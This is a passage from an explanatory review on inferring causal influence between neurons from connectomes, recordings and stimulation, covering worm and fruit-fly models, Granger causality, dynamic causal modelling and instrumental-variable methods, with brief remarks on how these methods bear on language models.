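The model can still produce responses in neurons that have no synapse from the stimulated one. A pulse of stimulation spreads through repeated multiplication by A, and higher powers of A cover longer routes, as powers of W did in the recurrent network. A also determines how quickly activity fades, so fitting it sets both the timing and strength of responses.

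After the fit, the researchers stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the results with responses in worms they had left out of the fitting. The model's predictions matched these responses 92% as well as repeated measurements of the responses matched each other. The predictions included pairs of neurons with no direct synapse, which affected each other in the model through signals that passed through several neurons. Models with the same number of weights but a shuffled connectome did much worse. Adding connections that the connectome lacks did not improve the predictions.

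| Model | Where weights may be nonzero | Source of signs and strengths | Agreement with measured responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randi and colleagues, from anatomy | at synapses | synapse counts and gene expression | R² below zero |
| Randi and colleagues, refitted | at synapses | stimulation data | improved, still poor |
| Creamer and colleagues | at synapses | stimulation data | 92% of reproducibility |
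| Creamer and colleagues, shuffled | at shuffled positions | stimulation data | much lower |
| Creamer and colleagues, extended | at synapses and elsewhere | stimulation data | no better than synapses alone |

The refitted model of Randi and colleagues and the model of Creamer and colleagues used the same kinds of information, but their results differ partly because the researchers scored them differently. Any disagreement between prediction and measurement lowers R², including disagreement due to variation between worms, which no model of an average worm could predict. The 92% is relative to the highest correlation that this variation allows. Suppose that responses in one group of worms correlated at 0.5 with responses in another. A model at 92% of this ceiling would have a correlation of 0.46 with the measurements and account for about 21% of their variance, so it could be close to the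 best possible model and still predict individual responses badly.

The models also differ. Randi and colleagues adjusted the signs and strengths of connections under a set of simplifying assumptions, whereas a linear dynamical model also learns its timing from the data. Learning the timing probably helped, although it is unclear from the published scores how much.

The best evidence that the positions of the synapses matter is that models built on a shuffled connectome did much worse than models built on the real one. Dvali and colleagues count 3,250 directed links in the head, out of 35,156 possible ones. If links at that density were scattered at random, two neurons would have on average about 1.6 routes of two synapses between them. There could then be a wired route for nearly any response, and a flexible model might fit the data whether or not signals really travelled that way. But a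 shuffled connectome has just as many links, so the real positions must carry information about the responses.

The two sets of results are compatible because the connectome shows which neurons are directly linked but not the weights of those links. By the same count, it rules out about 91% of the possible direct links in the head, which leaves far fewer weights to estimate. Synapse counts with signs guessed from gene expression proved to be poor substitutes for the weights, so Creamer and colleagues estimated them from the stimulation experiments. Their success therefore doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted the responses from the wiring diagram before stimulating the worms.

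Morrison and Young (2025) took a similar approach in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, which models 15 neurons involved in forward and backward crawling. They placed synapses only where the connectome has them but estimated their signs and strengths from recordings. They had reason to distrust the anatomy because many of these connections combine excitatory and inhibitory pairs of transmitter and receptor. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) point out in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* that the fruit fly connectome also gives the paths of influence but not their strength.

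A model can predict the responses of new worms well even if some of its fitted weights are wrong, because different sets of weights can produce similar responses, especially when a signal can take several routes. Leaving whole animals out of the fitting tests whether the weights carry over to another worm with the same genes, which is easier than predicting the effect of stimulating a neuron for the first time. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that the model does not show where its causal relationships come from. He suggested testing it on a part of the connectome that biologists already understand well, such as the sensory system.

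### How much travels outside the wires

Leifer's summary is that "most signaling is happening along the wires". The model supports this for responses averaged over many pairs and many worms, but it gives much weaker evidence about particular pairs. The 53 candidates for purely extrasynaptic signalling make up 4% of the 1,310 functional connections, so a model could miss all of them and still have nearly the same overall score. Creamer told The Transmitter that wireless signalling may be very important for an individual connection even if it accounts for little of the total, and that variation between animals could lead researchers to underestimate it.

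The fit may also hide extrasynaptic signals. If a peptide carries a signal between two neurons that a wired route also joins, the fitting procedure can strengthen the synapses along that route until they reproduce the response. The added connections would then not improve the fit. Comparing the model's predictions with responses in *unc-31* mutants could test for this. If the synaptic weights include the effects of peptide signals, a model fitted to worms without the mutation should predict responses that do not occur in the mutants.

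Maps of possible peptide signals suggest that peptides play a much larger role. *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling* (Sunil, Benali and Moutuou, 2026) compares the connectome with a map of 54,035 directed peptide links among all 302 neurons. For each pair of neurons, it adds up all the wired routes, multiplying a route's contribution by about 0.006 for each synapse it crosses. It then checks whether the total is larger than in randomly rewired networks in which each neuron keeps its number of connections.

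Only 5,254 of the peptide links joined pairs with unusually strong wired routes. Another 42,022, or 78%, joined pairs whose wired routes were no stronger than expected from the random networks, and Sunil and colleagues conclude that these links do not depend on the detailed layout of the synapses. The remaining 6,759 had no counterpart in their map of wired routes. CANL, CANR and M4, the three neurons that a worm cannot live without, have few synapses and are among the neurons with the most links of this last kind.

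A link on the peptide map means that one neuron expresses the gene for a peptide and the other expresses the gene for a matching receptor. Sunil and colleagues did not measure whether any signal passes between them, so the peptide map, like the synaptic one, shows possible rather than actual influence. Their 78% figure depends on treating a failure to beat the random networks as independence from the wiring, but the relation may just be too weak to detect.

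That would help to explain why the screen found only 53 pairs when the map has 54,035 possible links. The screen covered only the head and only responses within 30 seconds of a stimulus. A peptide that changes how strongly a neuron reacts to its other inputs, as neuromodulators do in the crab, might produce no response of its own in that time. Fast peptide signals may be weaker or rarer in larger animals, where peptides have to diffuse farther, so the fast responses seen in the worm may not occur in mammals.

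A wiring diagram may need to count chemical synapses and gap junctions separately. Both connect worm neurons, but gap junctions are channels that pass electric current directly from one neuron to another. In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) stimulated neurons in a simulation that included both kinds of connection but no peptides. Which neurons responded together depended strongly on the gap junctions. This result has not yet been tested in living worms, and Sar and colleagues still describe the exact relation between structure, activity and behaviour in the worm as unresolved.

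Yezerets, Mudrik and Charles (2025) argue in *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* that a model with a single set of weights, like that of Creamer and colleagues, describes an average over time and so cannot account for adaptation or learning. They cite recordings in which 20 to 30% of the worm's neurons changed how their activity related to behaviour between the first and second halves of a session. They also note that synaptic and peptide signals can take similar lengths of time in the worm, which makes them hard to tell apart by speed.

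The objection has merit because the stimulation data come from immobilised animals and the analysis averages over their internal states. A connection that works only in a hungry worm, for example, might look weak or absent in the average. Leifer's group plans to put worms into a particular state, such as hunger or arousal, and see how the responses change. It also plans to use optical sensors to measure neuropeptide release after stimulation.

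## Inferring influence from recorded activity alone

Stimulation experiments like those in the worm are not possible in most brains. Recordings are much easier to get, so neuroscientists have developed many methods for estimating influence from recorded activity alone.

These methods can be used to estimate either the wiring or the influence, but most tests check only the wiring. In a simulation, researchers already know the wiring because they specified it, but they would need many more runs to measure the influences.

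### Prediction as evidence of influence

Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, treats prediction as evidence of influence. X "Granger-causes" Y if X's past improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past achieves. The analyst fits two linear regressions, given here with constants left out:

Y(t) = Σ a_k Y(t − k) + ε(t)

Y(t) = Σ a′_k Y(t − k) + Σ b_k X(t − k) + η(t)

The Granger value compares the sizes of their errors:

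G(X → Y) = ln [Var(ε) / Var(η)]

Granger causality from signal X to signal Y is zero if X's past does not improve a prediction of Y made from Y's own past, and positive if it does. It has no sign, so it cannot distinguish excitation from inhibition. The method assumes that the signals are linearly related, that their statistics stay the same throughout the recording, and that the sampling is fast enough to show which signal came first. Transfer entropy, a related measure, does not assume linearity but needs much more data.

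The pairwise version of the method uses only X and Y. The conditional version adds all the other recorded units to both regressions, so it measures only how much X improves the prediction of Y beyond what those units provide. Neither version can correct for unrecorded units.

### Hidden common inputs

Suppose an unrecorded neuron H fires at random and drives both X and Y. Its signal reaches X after one time step and Y after two:

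X(t) = h · H(t − 1) + noise

Y(t) = h · H(t − 2) + b · X(t − 1) + noise

Here h is the strength of the hidden input and b is the strength of the real link from X to Y. H and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The table shows what the regression would estimate with unlimited data.

| Hidden input h | Real link b | Estimated link | Granger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
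| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1, with H recorded and included | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With h = 1 and no real link, X carries H's signal one step before Y does, so X's past predicts Y. The regression reports a link of 0.5, although setting X from outside would do nothing to Y. More data makes the false link look more certain. If the real link is −0.5, the hidden input cancels it and the regression reports no link. Zhang and Takahashi (2026), in *SPIDER*, warn of both errors. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* adds that unrecorded activity correlated over time distorts coupling estimates more when the coupling is strong. One remedy, instrumental variables, requires a source of variation that reaches Y only through X.

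Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues (2026), in *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*, tested how Granger causality handles a common input, using neural mass models, which simulate the average activity of whole populations of neurons. One region drove two others that had no link between them. As the researchers raised the strength of this shared drive from 20 to 120, the pairwise version of Granger causality reported a significant link between the two unlinked regions from a strength of 40, and the conditional version only from 100. In a network of seven regions with excitatory links, the conditional version found nearly all the real links and a few false ones when the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The pairwise version found many false links.

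The conditional version was wrong at a strength of 100 even though the shared source was among the recorded regions, so recording a shared source does not always prevent this kind of error.

### When every neuron is recorded

Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete showed that this problem is general in strongly recurrent networks. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) reports that estimates of connectivity in these networks are systematically biased, even with unlimited data from every neuron. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) traces the bias to a mismatch between the process that generated the data and the statistical model fitted to it, and some mismatch is inevitable with real data.

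In the chain from A to B to C, including B in the regression should remove the apparent link from A to C, but only if the model describes B's effect on C correctly. If the model gets that effect slightly wrong, some of the correlation between A and C remains, and the regression attributes it to a direct link that doesn't exist. In a strongly recurrent network, nearly all neurons correlate with one another, so this error can occur for many pairs, and the method typically infers too many connections.

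Das and Fiete's result is relevant to language models because researchers can record every unit in them. Even with a complete recording, a method that fits a simplified model to the activations could infer influence incorrectly.

Das and Fiete suggest suppressing the network's activity with a simple input and recording the network while it is far from its usual state. Medical Xpress (2020) quotes them as writing that simple correlation on enough data of this kind could give much better estimates than sophisticated algorithms on ordinary recordings. This method requires intervening in the network as well as recording it, but it takes far less work than stimulating neurons one by one.

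### Fitting a model with hidden neural states

Granger causality takes the measured signals at face value. This causes trouble with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood supply that lag behind neural activity by seconds, and by different amounts in different regions. Dynamic causal modelling includes a model of the distortion. A simple version has two equations:

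dx/dt = Ax + Cu

y = g(x) + noise

The vector x holds the hidden neural activity of each region, u holds the outside inputs, and the entries of A are the direct couplings between regions. The function g converts neural activity into the measured signal y.

The analyst proposes several wirings, each of which sets some entries of A to zero, and fits all of them to the data. The comparison between them uses the model evidence:

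p(y | m) = ∫ p(y | θ, m) p(θ | m) dθ

This is the probability of the recording under wiring m, averaged over the parameter values θ that the analyst considered plausible beforehand. The averaging penalises unnecessary flexibility, because a flexible model spreads its probability over many recordings that did not occur. The integral is usually too hard to compute, so the standard software approximates it by assuming the uncertainty about the parameters follows a single bell curve.

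The result depends on the equations, the prior assumptions about θ and the list of candidates. If the true wiring is not on the list, the comparison still ranks an incorrect candidate highest.

In *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008) checked both methods in rats with a genetic form of epilepsy. Earlier recordings had shown that the seizures start in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The researchers took fMRI scans during seizures and later recorded from electrodes in the cortex, the thalamus and the striatum. On average, the first spike peaked in the cortex 5.5 milliseconds earlier than in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds earlier than in the striatum. A separate analysis of the electrode signals also identified the cortex as the driver.

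Granger causality on the raw fMRI signals identified the striatum instead of the cortex. The blood response was much slower in the cortex, with a half-width of 21 seconds compared with 7 in the thalamus and 8.5 in the striatum, so the cortex seemed to respond late even though it acted first. Once the researchers had estimated each region's blood response and removed its effect, Granger causality identified the cortex. Dynamic causal modelling, which makes this correction as part of the fit, also favoured the cortex for the group as a whole, but the striatum in one rat.

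After the correction, Granger causality also indicated an influence from the striatum on the thalamus (p = 0.046), but the electrodes showed no consistent direction between the two. The electrodes, too, only recorded activity, so the study checks a slow, indirect recording against a fast, direct one, and neither shows what would happen if someone stimulated the cortex.

### The right wiring with the wrong strengths

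Asadpour, Azimi and Wong-Lin (2026), in *Limitations of Variational Laplace-Based Dynamic Causal Modelling for Multistable Cortical Circuits*, tested the method on three simulated circuits that have more than one stable pattern of activity. Each circuit had two linked columns of cortex. The first settled into one of two states, similar to a choice between two options. The second alternated between two oscillations (period doubling), and the third was chaotic.

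The researchers made the test easier by giving the method the true values of all connections within each column, so it had to estimate only the links between columns. It also had only three candidate wirings to choose from, one of which was correct.

The standard method chose the correct wiring for all three circuits but got the strengths wrong. In the decision circuit, the two columns influenced each other equally, but the estimated strengths were unequal, which would bias the circuit towards one option. When the researchers ran the other two circuits with the estimated strengths, both produced a single regular oscillation instead of period doubling or chaos. A variant of the method that fits frequency spectra instead of time courses mostly chose the wrong wiring for these two circuits.

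The most worrying result came from a control circuit with a single steady state, where the approximations should work best. The fitted model closely reproduced the circuit's activity but underestimated the links between columns by several orders of magnitude. Other parts of the model had compensated for the error, and the software had rescaled the data, which removed the information about absolute size.

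This weakens a check that Laasch and colleagues propose for cases in which nobody knows the true wiring. The control circuit would have passed their check, which is to simulate the network with the estimated connections and see whether it reproduces the recorded activity.

### How the network's state changes the answer

Pelle and colleagues also varied the outside input to one of two linked regions while keeping the link at a fixed strength. The Granger value from that region fell close to zero when its input was very low, which left the region almost silent, or very high, which saturated it. In both cases the region's activity hardly varied.

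A Granger causality value near zero is wrong as a measure of wiring, because the link was still there, but it is partly right as a measure of influence. A region with constant activity causes none of the moment-to-moment changes in its target, although silencing a saturated region could still change the target a great deal. Granger causality detects only the influence of changes that occurred during the recording.

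The size of a Granger value is also hard to interpret. Pelle and colleagues made the link from a region with a fast rhythm (gamma) to one with a slow rhythm (theta) six times stronger, and the pairwise value rose tenfold, from 0.2 to 2.0. Strengthening the link from the slow region to the fast one by the same factor had only a minor effect. In six small networks with both excitatory and inhibitory links, the method overestimated the inhibitory links relative to the excitatory ones. A change in one link's value is therefore more informative than a comparison between two links.

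Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, examined on a larger scale how a network's state affects the inference of its links. They simulated 512 neurons in 64 small groups, varied the strength of excitation and the amount of random noise, and inferred the links using a form of transfer entropy designed for neural activity. With strong excitation and little noise, the neurons fired in bursts that spread through the whole network, which makes direct links hard to tell from indirect ones. With weak excitation and a lot of noise, the activity was mostly random. They recovered the links best between these extremes.

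Longer axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to others, produced more links between groups. The table gives the best results under the strictest of three thresholds for accepting a link. The two figures in each row may come from different simulations.

| Average axon length | Highest share of real links found | Highest share of inferred links that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 74% | 43% |
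| 0.7 mm | 62% | 47% |
| 1.5 mm | 43% | 53% |
| 3.0 mm | 26% | 48% |

Even under the best conditions, about half of the inferred links did not exist. This is still much better than guessing, since only about 1 to 4% of the possible links were real. The errors were partly systematic. The inferred networks always contained too many two-way links, so an analyst relying on them would overestimate how often neurons connect in both directions.

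The best method also depends on the network. Laasch and colleagues compared lagged correlation, which infers a link's direction from the delay at which two signals correlate most strongly, with a derivative-based method, which uses the signals' rates of change. In sparse, nonlinear networks with transmission delays, a combination of the two worked best, and lagged correlation was reliable only when neurons had at most five inputs. In linear networks without delays, the derivative-based method recovered the wiring almost perfectly, even when the networks were large and dense. All these networks were purely excitatory. On recordings from the worm, the methods performed about equally well. An analyst who does not know what kind of network produced a recording therefore has little basis for choosing between the methods.

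### Conditions for successful recovery

Some simulations have recovered the wiring almost completely. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* fitted a statistical model to the spikes of 1,000 simulated neurons and misclassified fewer than 1% of the possible connections under ideal conditions.

*Quantitative relations among causality measures with applications to nonlinear pulse-output network reconstruction* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that pairwise Granger causality can identify which neurons are linked even when most of the network is hidden. The researchers simulated 100 excitatory neurons with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a detailed model of how neurons produce spikes, and linked them at random with a probability of 0.25. Every linked pair had a higher Granger causality value than any unlinked pair, even when the researchers used the spikes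 of only 20 neurons and ignored the other 80.

Hidden inputs caused little error because each connection was weak. A single spike changed the receiving neuron's probability of spiking by less than 0.01. An effect that crosses two links is roughly the product of two such numbers, so it is at least a hundred times weaker than a direct effect. Weak shared inputs produce similarly small false links. In the earlier example, a hidden input of strength 0.1 produced a false link of only 0.01.

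Many weak inputs can still add up if they rise and fall together. Tian and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a linked pair scores higher than an unlinked one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With moderately correlated outside inputs, the AUC stayed above 0.88. For networks that included inhibitory neurons, they report only that the AUC exceeded 0.71. Using only the periods when the neurons were not synchronised raised the AUC above 0.99 in both cases. The approach also depends on spikes. With continuous voltages, which change little from one moment to the next, the measures based on simple correlation could give the wrong wiring.

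Tian and colleagues also report AUCs above 0.97 for recordings from the mouse brain, but this is much weaker evidence because they did not know which recorded neurons had synapses between them. Instead, they fitted two overlapping curves to the distribution of scores, took one to represent linked pairs and the other unlinked pairs, and calculated how well the scores separated the two. The result shows that two such groups fit the scores well, but not that the higher-scoring pairs are connected.

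Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, separate direct from indirect links by their speed. A signal that passes through intermediate neurons arrives later and more smoothed out, so direct links dominate the fastest fluctuations. For a broad class of large networks, they prove that

C = G Λ G†, with G = (I − V)⁻¹

where C holds the correlations between neurons at a given frequency, Λ the noise that drives each neuron, and † marks the conjugate transpose. V_ij is the effective direct connection from neuron j to neuron i. It combines the strength and time course of the synapse with the gain of neuron i, which is how strongly that neuron responds to input in its current state. At high frequencies the equation reduces to

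C_ij ≈ V_ij C_jj + C_ii V_ji*

where * marks the complex conjugate. The recordings of the two neurons supply everything except V_ij and V_ji. The analyst can separate these two unknowns because a synapse acts only after a delay, so the effect of j on i and the effect of i on j appear at opposite time lags.

The researchers tested this on a simulated network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, using 5.6 hours of spikes from 200 of the 1,000 neurons. The estimated strengths correlated with the true strengths at 0.86 for excitatory synapses and 0.99 for inhibitory synapses, which were on average four times as strong.

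The method needs a network whose neurons fire asynchronously and whose overall activity stays stable. Neurons in such a network correlate only weakly, unlike those in the strongly correlated networks that Das and Fiete studied. The method also needs precise measurements of fast fluctuations, so fMRI, with a resolution of about two seconds, is too slow. The analyst does not have to specify how the neurons work, which makes a mismatch between model and network less likely.

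### From recovered links to influence

The correlations of 0.86 and 0.99 are for effective connections, not synapses. V includes each neuron's gain, so it describes direct influence in the network's current state and would change if the gain changed, even with the same synapses.

Calculating influence over all paths requires the inverse (I − V)⁻¹, as in the linear recurrent network. This inverse depends on V for every neuron, including the 800 outside the sample. So although Wakhloo and Mizera can recover direct links from a fifth of the network, those links alone do not determine the effect of stimulating one of the neurons.

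The same gap affects tests on real brains. Zhang and Takahashi combined recordings from 43 sessions in 12 laboratories to estimate directed interactions among 50 areas of the mouse brain, which nobody had recorded all at once. The strongest interactions matched the projections in an anatomical atlas with an AUC of about 0.9. This is good evidence that the method can find wiring in real recordings, but weaker evidence about influence. An atlas shows which areas send fibres to which others, and in the worm many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse did not respond to each other's stimulation.

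## Wiring diagrams combined with recordings, tasks or stimulation

Analysts using Granger causality or dynamic causal modelling must infer from recordings which units are linked. For the fruit fly, whose brain has more than 100,000 neurons, a connectome already shows these links. Researchers who use it need other data only for what it leaves out, mainly the strength of each link and the properties of each neuron, such as how readily it responds to input. They have tried to estimate these values from stimulation experiments, the tasks a circuit performs and recordings of some of its neurons.

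### A laser as an instrumental variable

Pospisil and colleagues want to measure how strongly each neuron in the fly brain directly affects every other, which they call the "effectome". They propose using a statistical technique called instrumental variables. An instrument is a source of variation that comes from outside the system and affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Here the instrument is a laser whose power varies at random. The supposed cause is the activity of neuron X, which researchers have engineered to respond to light, and the outcome is the activity of a downstream neuron, Y. An unseen input, Z, may drive both neurons.

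The laser's power is random, so it has no relation to Z. The researchers first measure how X's activity covaries with the laser, which shows how strongly the light drives X. They then measure how Y's activity one time step later covaries with the laser. Light can reach Y only through X, so this second number is the effect of the light on X multiplied by the effect of X on Y. Dividing removes the first factor:

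effect of X on Y = Cov(Y(t + 1), L(t)) / Cov(X(t), L(t))

In the earlier example, input from a hidden neuron exactly masked a real link of −0.5 from X to Y, so regression gave an estimate of 0. Suppose a laser with a variance of 1 now also drives X with a strength of 2. The laser's covariance is 2 with X and −1 with Y, and dividing the second by the first gives the true value of −0.5. Ordinary regression of Y on X in the same data gives −0.33, because the hidden neuron still causes part of X's activity.

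The result is a direct effect, because a signal that passes through other neurons takes more than one time step. The analyst must therefore know how long a signal takes to cross one link. The method also fails if the light reaches other neurons that affect Y, and it becomes very noisy if the light barely changes X, because the divisor is then close to zero.

Stimulation alone would not solve the problem of hidden inputs. *A causal inference approach of monosynapses from spike trains* (2024) simulates two unconnected neurons with a shared input, and their activity remains strongly correlated during stimulation. Light adds to a neuron's other inputs, whereas overwriting an activation in a language model replaces them. The instrumental variable method still works because it uses only the part of Y's activity that follows the laser.

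### The connectome as a prior

Pospisil and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of 121,327 fly neurons, which have about 14.7 billion possible direct effects on one another. They made the true effects proportional to synapse counts, stimulated one neuron and recorded all the others. The estimates were right on average but very noisy. Only about 0.01% of neuron pairs in the fly brain share a synapse, so most of the total error came from small false effects estimated for neurons with no link to the stimulated one.

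To reduce this noise, the researchers gave each effect a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they expect before seeing any data. Each prior is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the number of synapses, with a positive sign for excitatory synapses and a negative sign for inhibitory ones. The curve is wide for pairs with many synapses and very narrow, but never of zero width, for pairs with none. For a single effect, the calculation reduces to a weighted average:

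estimate = (n × estimate from data + k × centre of prior) / (n + k)

In this formula, n is the number of samples and k is the number of samples that the prior is worth, which is larger for a narrower prior. Suppose the prior is centred on 0.5 and worth 100 samples, but the true effect is zero. The estimate will be about 0.25 after 100 samples, 0.05 after 900 and 0.005 after 9,900. A wrong prior therefore delays an accurate estimate but does not prevent one, because k stays fixed as n grows. If the prior had zero width, no amount of data could change the estimate. The worm model of Creamer and colleagues has this limitation for pairs of neurons with no synapse between them.

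In the simulation, the prior reduced the squared error by at least a factor of ten at every amount of data. With the most data, the estimates with the prior accounted for most of the variance in the true effects, while those without it had an R² no better than zero. The researchers shifted the true effects at random so that the prior was never exactly right. But they drew these shifts from the same bell curves that the method assumes, and they kept the effect at zero for every pair without a synapse, so the test favoured the prior. They also chose the noise level and laser strength by hand, and they note that progress would be much slower with many other settings.

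No one has yet measured a fly's effectome. The experiment would need voltage recordings from selected neurons, independent stimulation of each one and a way to match those neurons to the connectome. These techniques existed in 2024, but nobody had combined them in the fly. Kyllmann and Keesey still describe the effectome as a goal in their September 2026 review in *Connectomes*.

Even a successful experiment would describe only small changes in one brain state. In a more realistic simulation with nonlinear neurons, the estimate approached the Jacobian at the neurons' current voltages. Pospisil and colleagues recommend weak stimulation because strong stimulation moves the neurons through many states, so the estimate becomes an average over them.

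One experiment also could not cover the whole brain, so the researchers suggest starting with the groups of neurons that, according to the wiring, should sustain the strongest patterns of activity. Each of the top ten patterns depends mainly on about 50 neurons. However, this ranking relies on the same synapse counts that the experiment is meant to correct. *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to choose the next neuron to stimulate during an experiment.

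### How good the synapse counts are on their own

The closer synapse counts are to the real effects, the more the prior reduces the data needed. Synapse counts predicted responses poorly in the worm but much better in part of the fly brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons. Each spike changed the voltage of the receiving neurons in proportion to the signed synapse count. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse, and the other constants came from earlier research on flies.

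They then used light to stimulate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, to test whether each would activate MN9. This motor neuron helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ.

| Prediction of the model | Cell types | Cell types that caused extension in living flies |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fires | 11 | 10 |
| MN9 stays silent | 95 | 4 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types (95%). Always predicting silence would have been right for 87%, so overall accuracy is less informative than the model's detection of 10 of the 14 types that had an effect, with only one false positive. The model's behavior also depended on its connection weights. Strong activation of sugar-sensing neurons always made MN9 fire in the original model, but did so in only 1 of 100 simulations after Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights.

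Some of the model's errors have likely explanations. Stimulating a cell type called Phantom makes a fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron. All the neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so stimulating Phantom there removes no inhibition and has no effect. Usnea, another cell type whose effect the model failed to predict, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

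This test was easier than the one in the worm, where Randi and colleagues tried to predict how large the response would be in thousands of pairs of neurons. Predicting whether one motor neuron fires at all requires much less accurate weights.

### Training the model on the circuit's task

Shiu and colleagues assumed that all synapses in the brain are equally strong. A model of the fly's visual system instead let their strength depend on the types of neuron they connect, and found the values by training. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, defined the weight from neuron j to neuron i as

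w_ij = α · σ · N

where N is the number of synapses, σ is their sign and α is the strength of one synapse. Anatomical and genetic data determine N and σ. Training sets α, which is the same for all connections between the same two cell types.

The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 free parameters: 604 synapse strengths, plus a time constant and a resting voltage for each type. A network with no constraints would need about 2.2 billion parameters. The assumption that the visual system repeats the same circuit 721 times across the eye alone reduces that to about 3 million.

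The researchers trained 50 copies of the model on clips from an animated film to estimate how each part of the image was moving. They used no recordings of neural activity. A small decoder network turned the simulated activity into an estimate of motion, but it received the activity from only one moment at a time, so the fly circuit had to detect the motion itself.

The researchers compared the trained models with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The median of the ten best models correctly predicted whether neurons respond more to light or to dark for all 32 cell types where this was known. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark edges.

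| Anatomical information | Trained on motion | Light or dark preference | Whether a neuron responds to direction | Which direction it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links, signs and synapse counts | yes | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| Links, signs and synapse counts | no | accurate | poor | poor |
| Links and signs | yes | accurate | accurate | poor |
| Only which cell types connect | yes | poor | poor | poor |

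Training was therefore essential for predicting direction preference but unnecessary for predicting light or dark preference. It could not replace detailed wiring, and the version in the last row also had far more free parameters, 11,593 according to *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026).

Lappalainen and colleagues compared their models with neurons' responses to visual stimuli, which gives less direct evidence about causal influence than the proboscis experiment does. A model could correctly predict the activity of every neuron and still be wrong about the effect of silencing one.

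Good task performance is also weak evidence that the wiring is right. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained the same visual model with real and rewired connections. The network with real wiring seemed to learn faster when both started from parameters already trained with that wiring (an error of 0.514 after five steps, compared with 0.698). The advantage disappeared when both started from scratch. It was also absent when rewiring preserved each neuron's number of connections (0.516 and 0.517), though Dhiman rewired at most a third of the connections in that comparison. Every comparison stopped within ten training steps, so the real wiring might still help later.

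### Recording some neurons to settle the ambiguity

The 50 visual models had the same wiring and nearly the same task performance, but they made different predictions about some neurons. T4c neurons respond to upward motion in real flies. In one group of models they did the same, in another they responded to downward motion, and in a third they had no preferred direction. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group's error was only 0.4% lower than the reversed group's. The reversed models also swapped the light and dark preferences of Mi4 and Mi9, two types of neuron that inhibit T4c. Keeping only the models that match recordings of T4c would therefore correct the predictions for all three types.

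This kind of ambiguity matters when predicting the effects of interventions. Suppose A drives B and B drives C, with both weights known to be 1, but each neuron multiplies its input by an unknown gain. C's activity equals A's whether the gains of B and C are 2 and 0.5 or 0.5 and 2, so recordings of A and C alone cannot distinguish the two cases. But raising B's activity by one from outside would raise C's by 0.5 in the first case and by 2 in the second. Recording B as well would show which case holds. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes a similar problem within single neurons, where very different internal parameters can produce the same firing pattern but different responses to the same perturbation.

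Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many neurons researchers would need to record to predict the activity of the rest. They simulated pairs of networks, a "teacher" that stood for the real brain and a "student" that had the teacher's weights but not its neurons' gains and other properties. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers used fly connectomes, one from a larva's movement circuit and one from the circuit that tracks an adult's heading.

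A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning how many independent patterns it takes to describe what all the neurons do together, and not on the size of the network. A large network whose neurons follow a few shared patterns may need fewer recordings than a small one with more varied activity. A student without the teacher's weights matched the recorded neurons but failed to predict the unrecorded ones. The theory also identifies which neurons to record next for the greatest improvement.

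The student in these simulations had exactly the right weights, which no connectome provides. Small errors in the weights can matter a lot in the heading circuit. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) trained networks on connectomes of four flies to remember a direction. The networks remembered it to within about 1.6 degrees, but changing all the weights by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees.

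They then trained more robust networks by adding noise and moved each one to a different version of the wiring. Some versions came from the same fly and differed only in how the brain images were processed. The table gives the median error before and after they refitted about 30 gains, one for each cell type. Guessing would give an error of 90 degrees.

| New wiring | Error before refitting | Error after refitting |
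|---|---|---|
| Same fly, different filtering of weak links | 45° | 8° |
| Same fly, different synapse detector | 83° | 61° |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° |

A circuit that holds a memory through finely balanced feedback is unusually sensitive to its weights, so other circuits may tolerate more error. Still, the result means fitted gains partly correct for errors in one particular connectome and may not describe the neurons.

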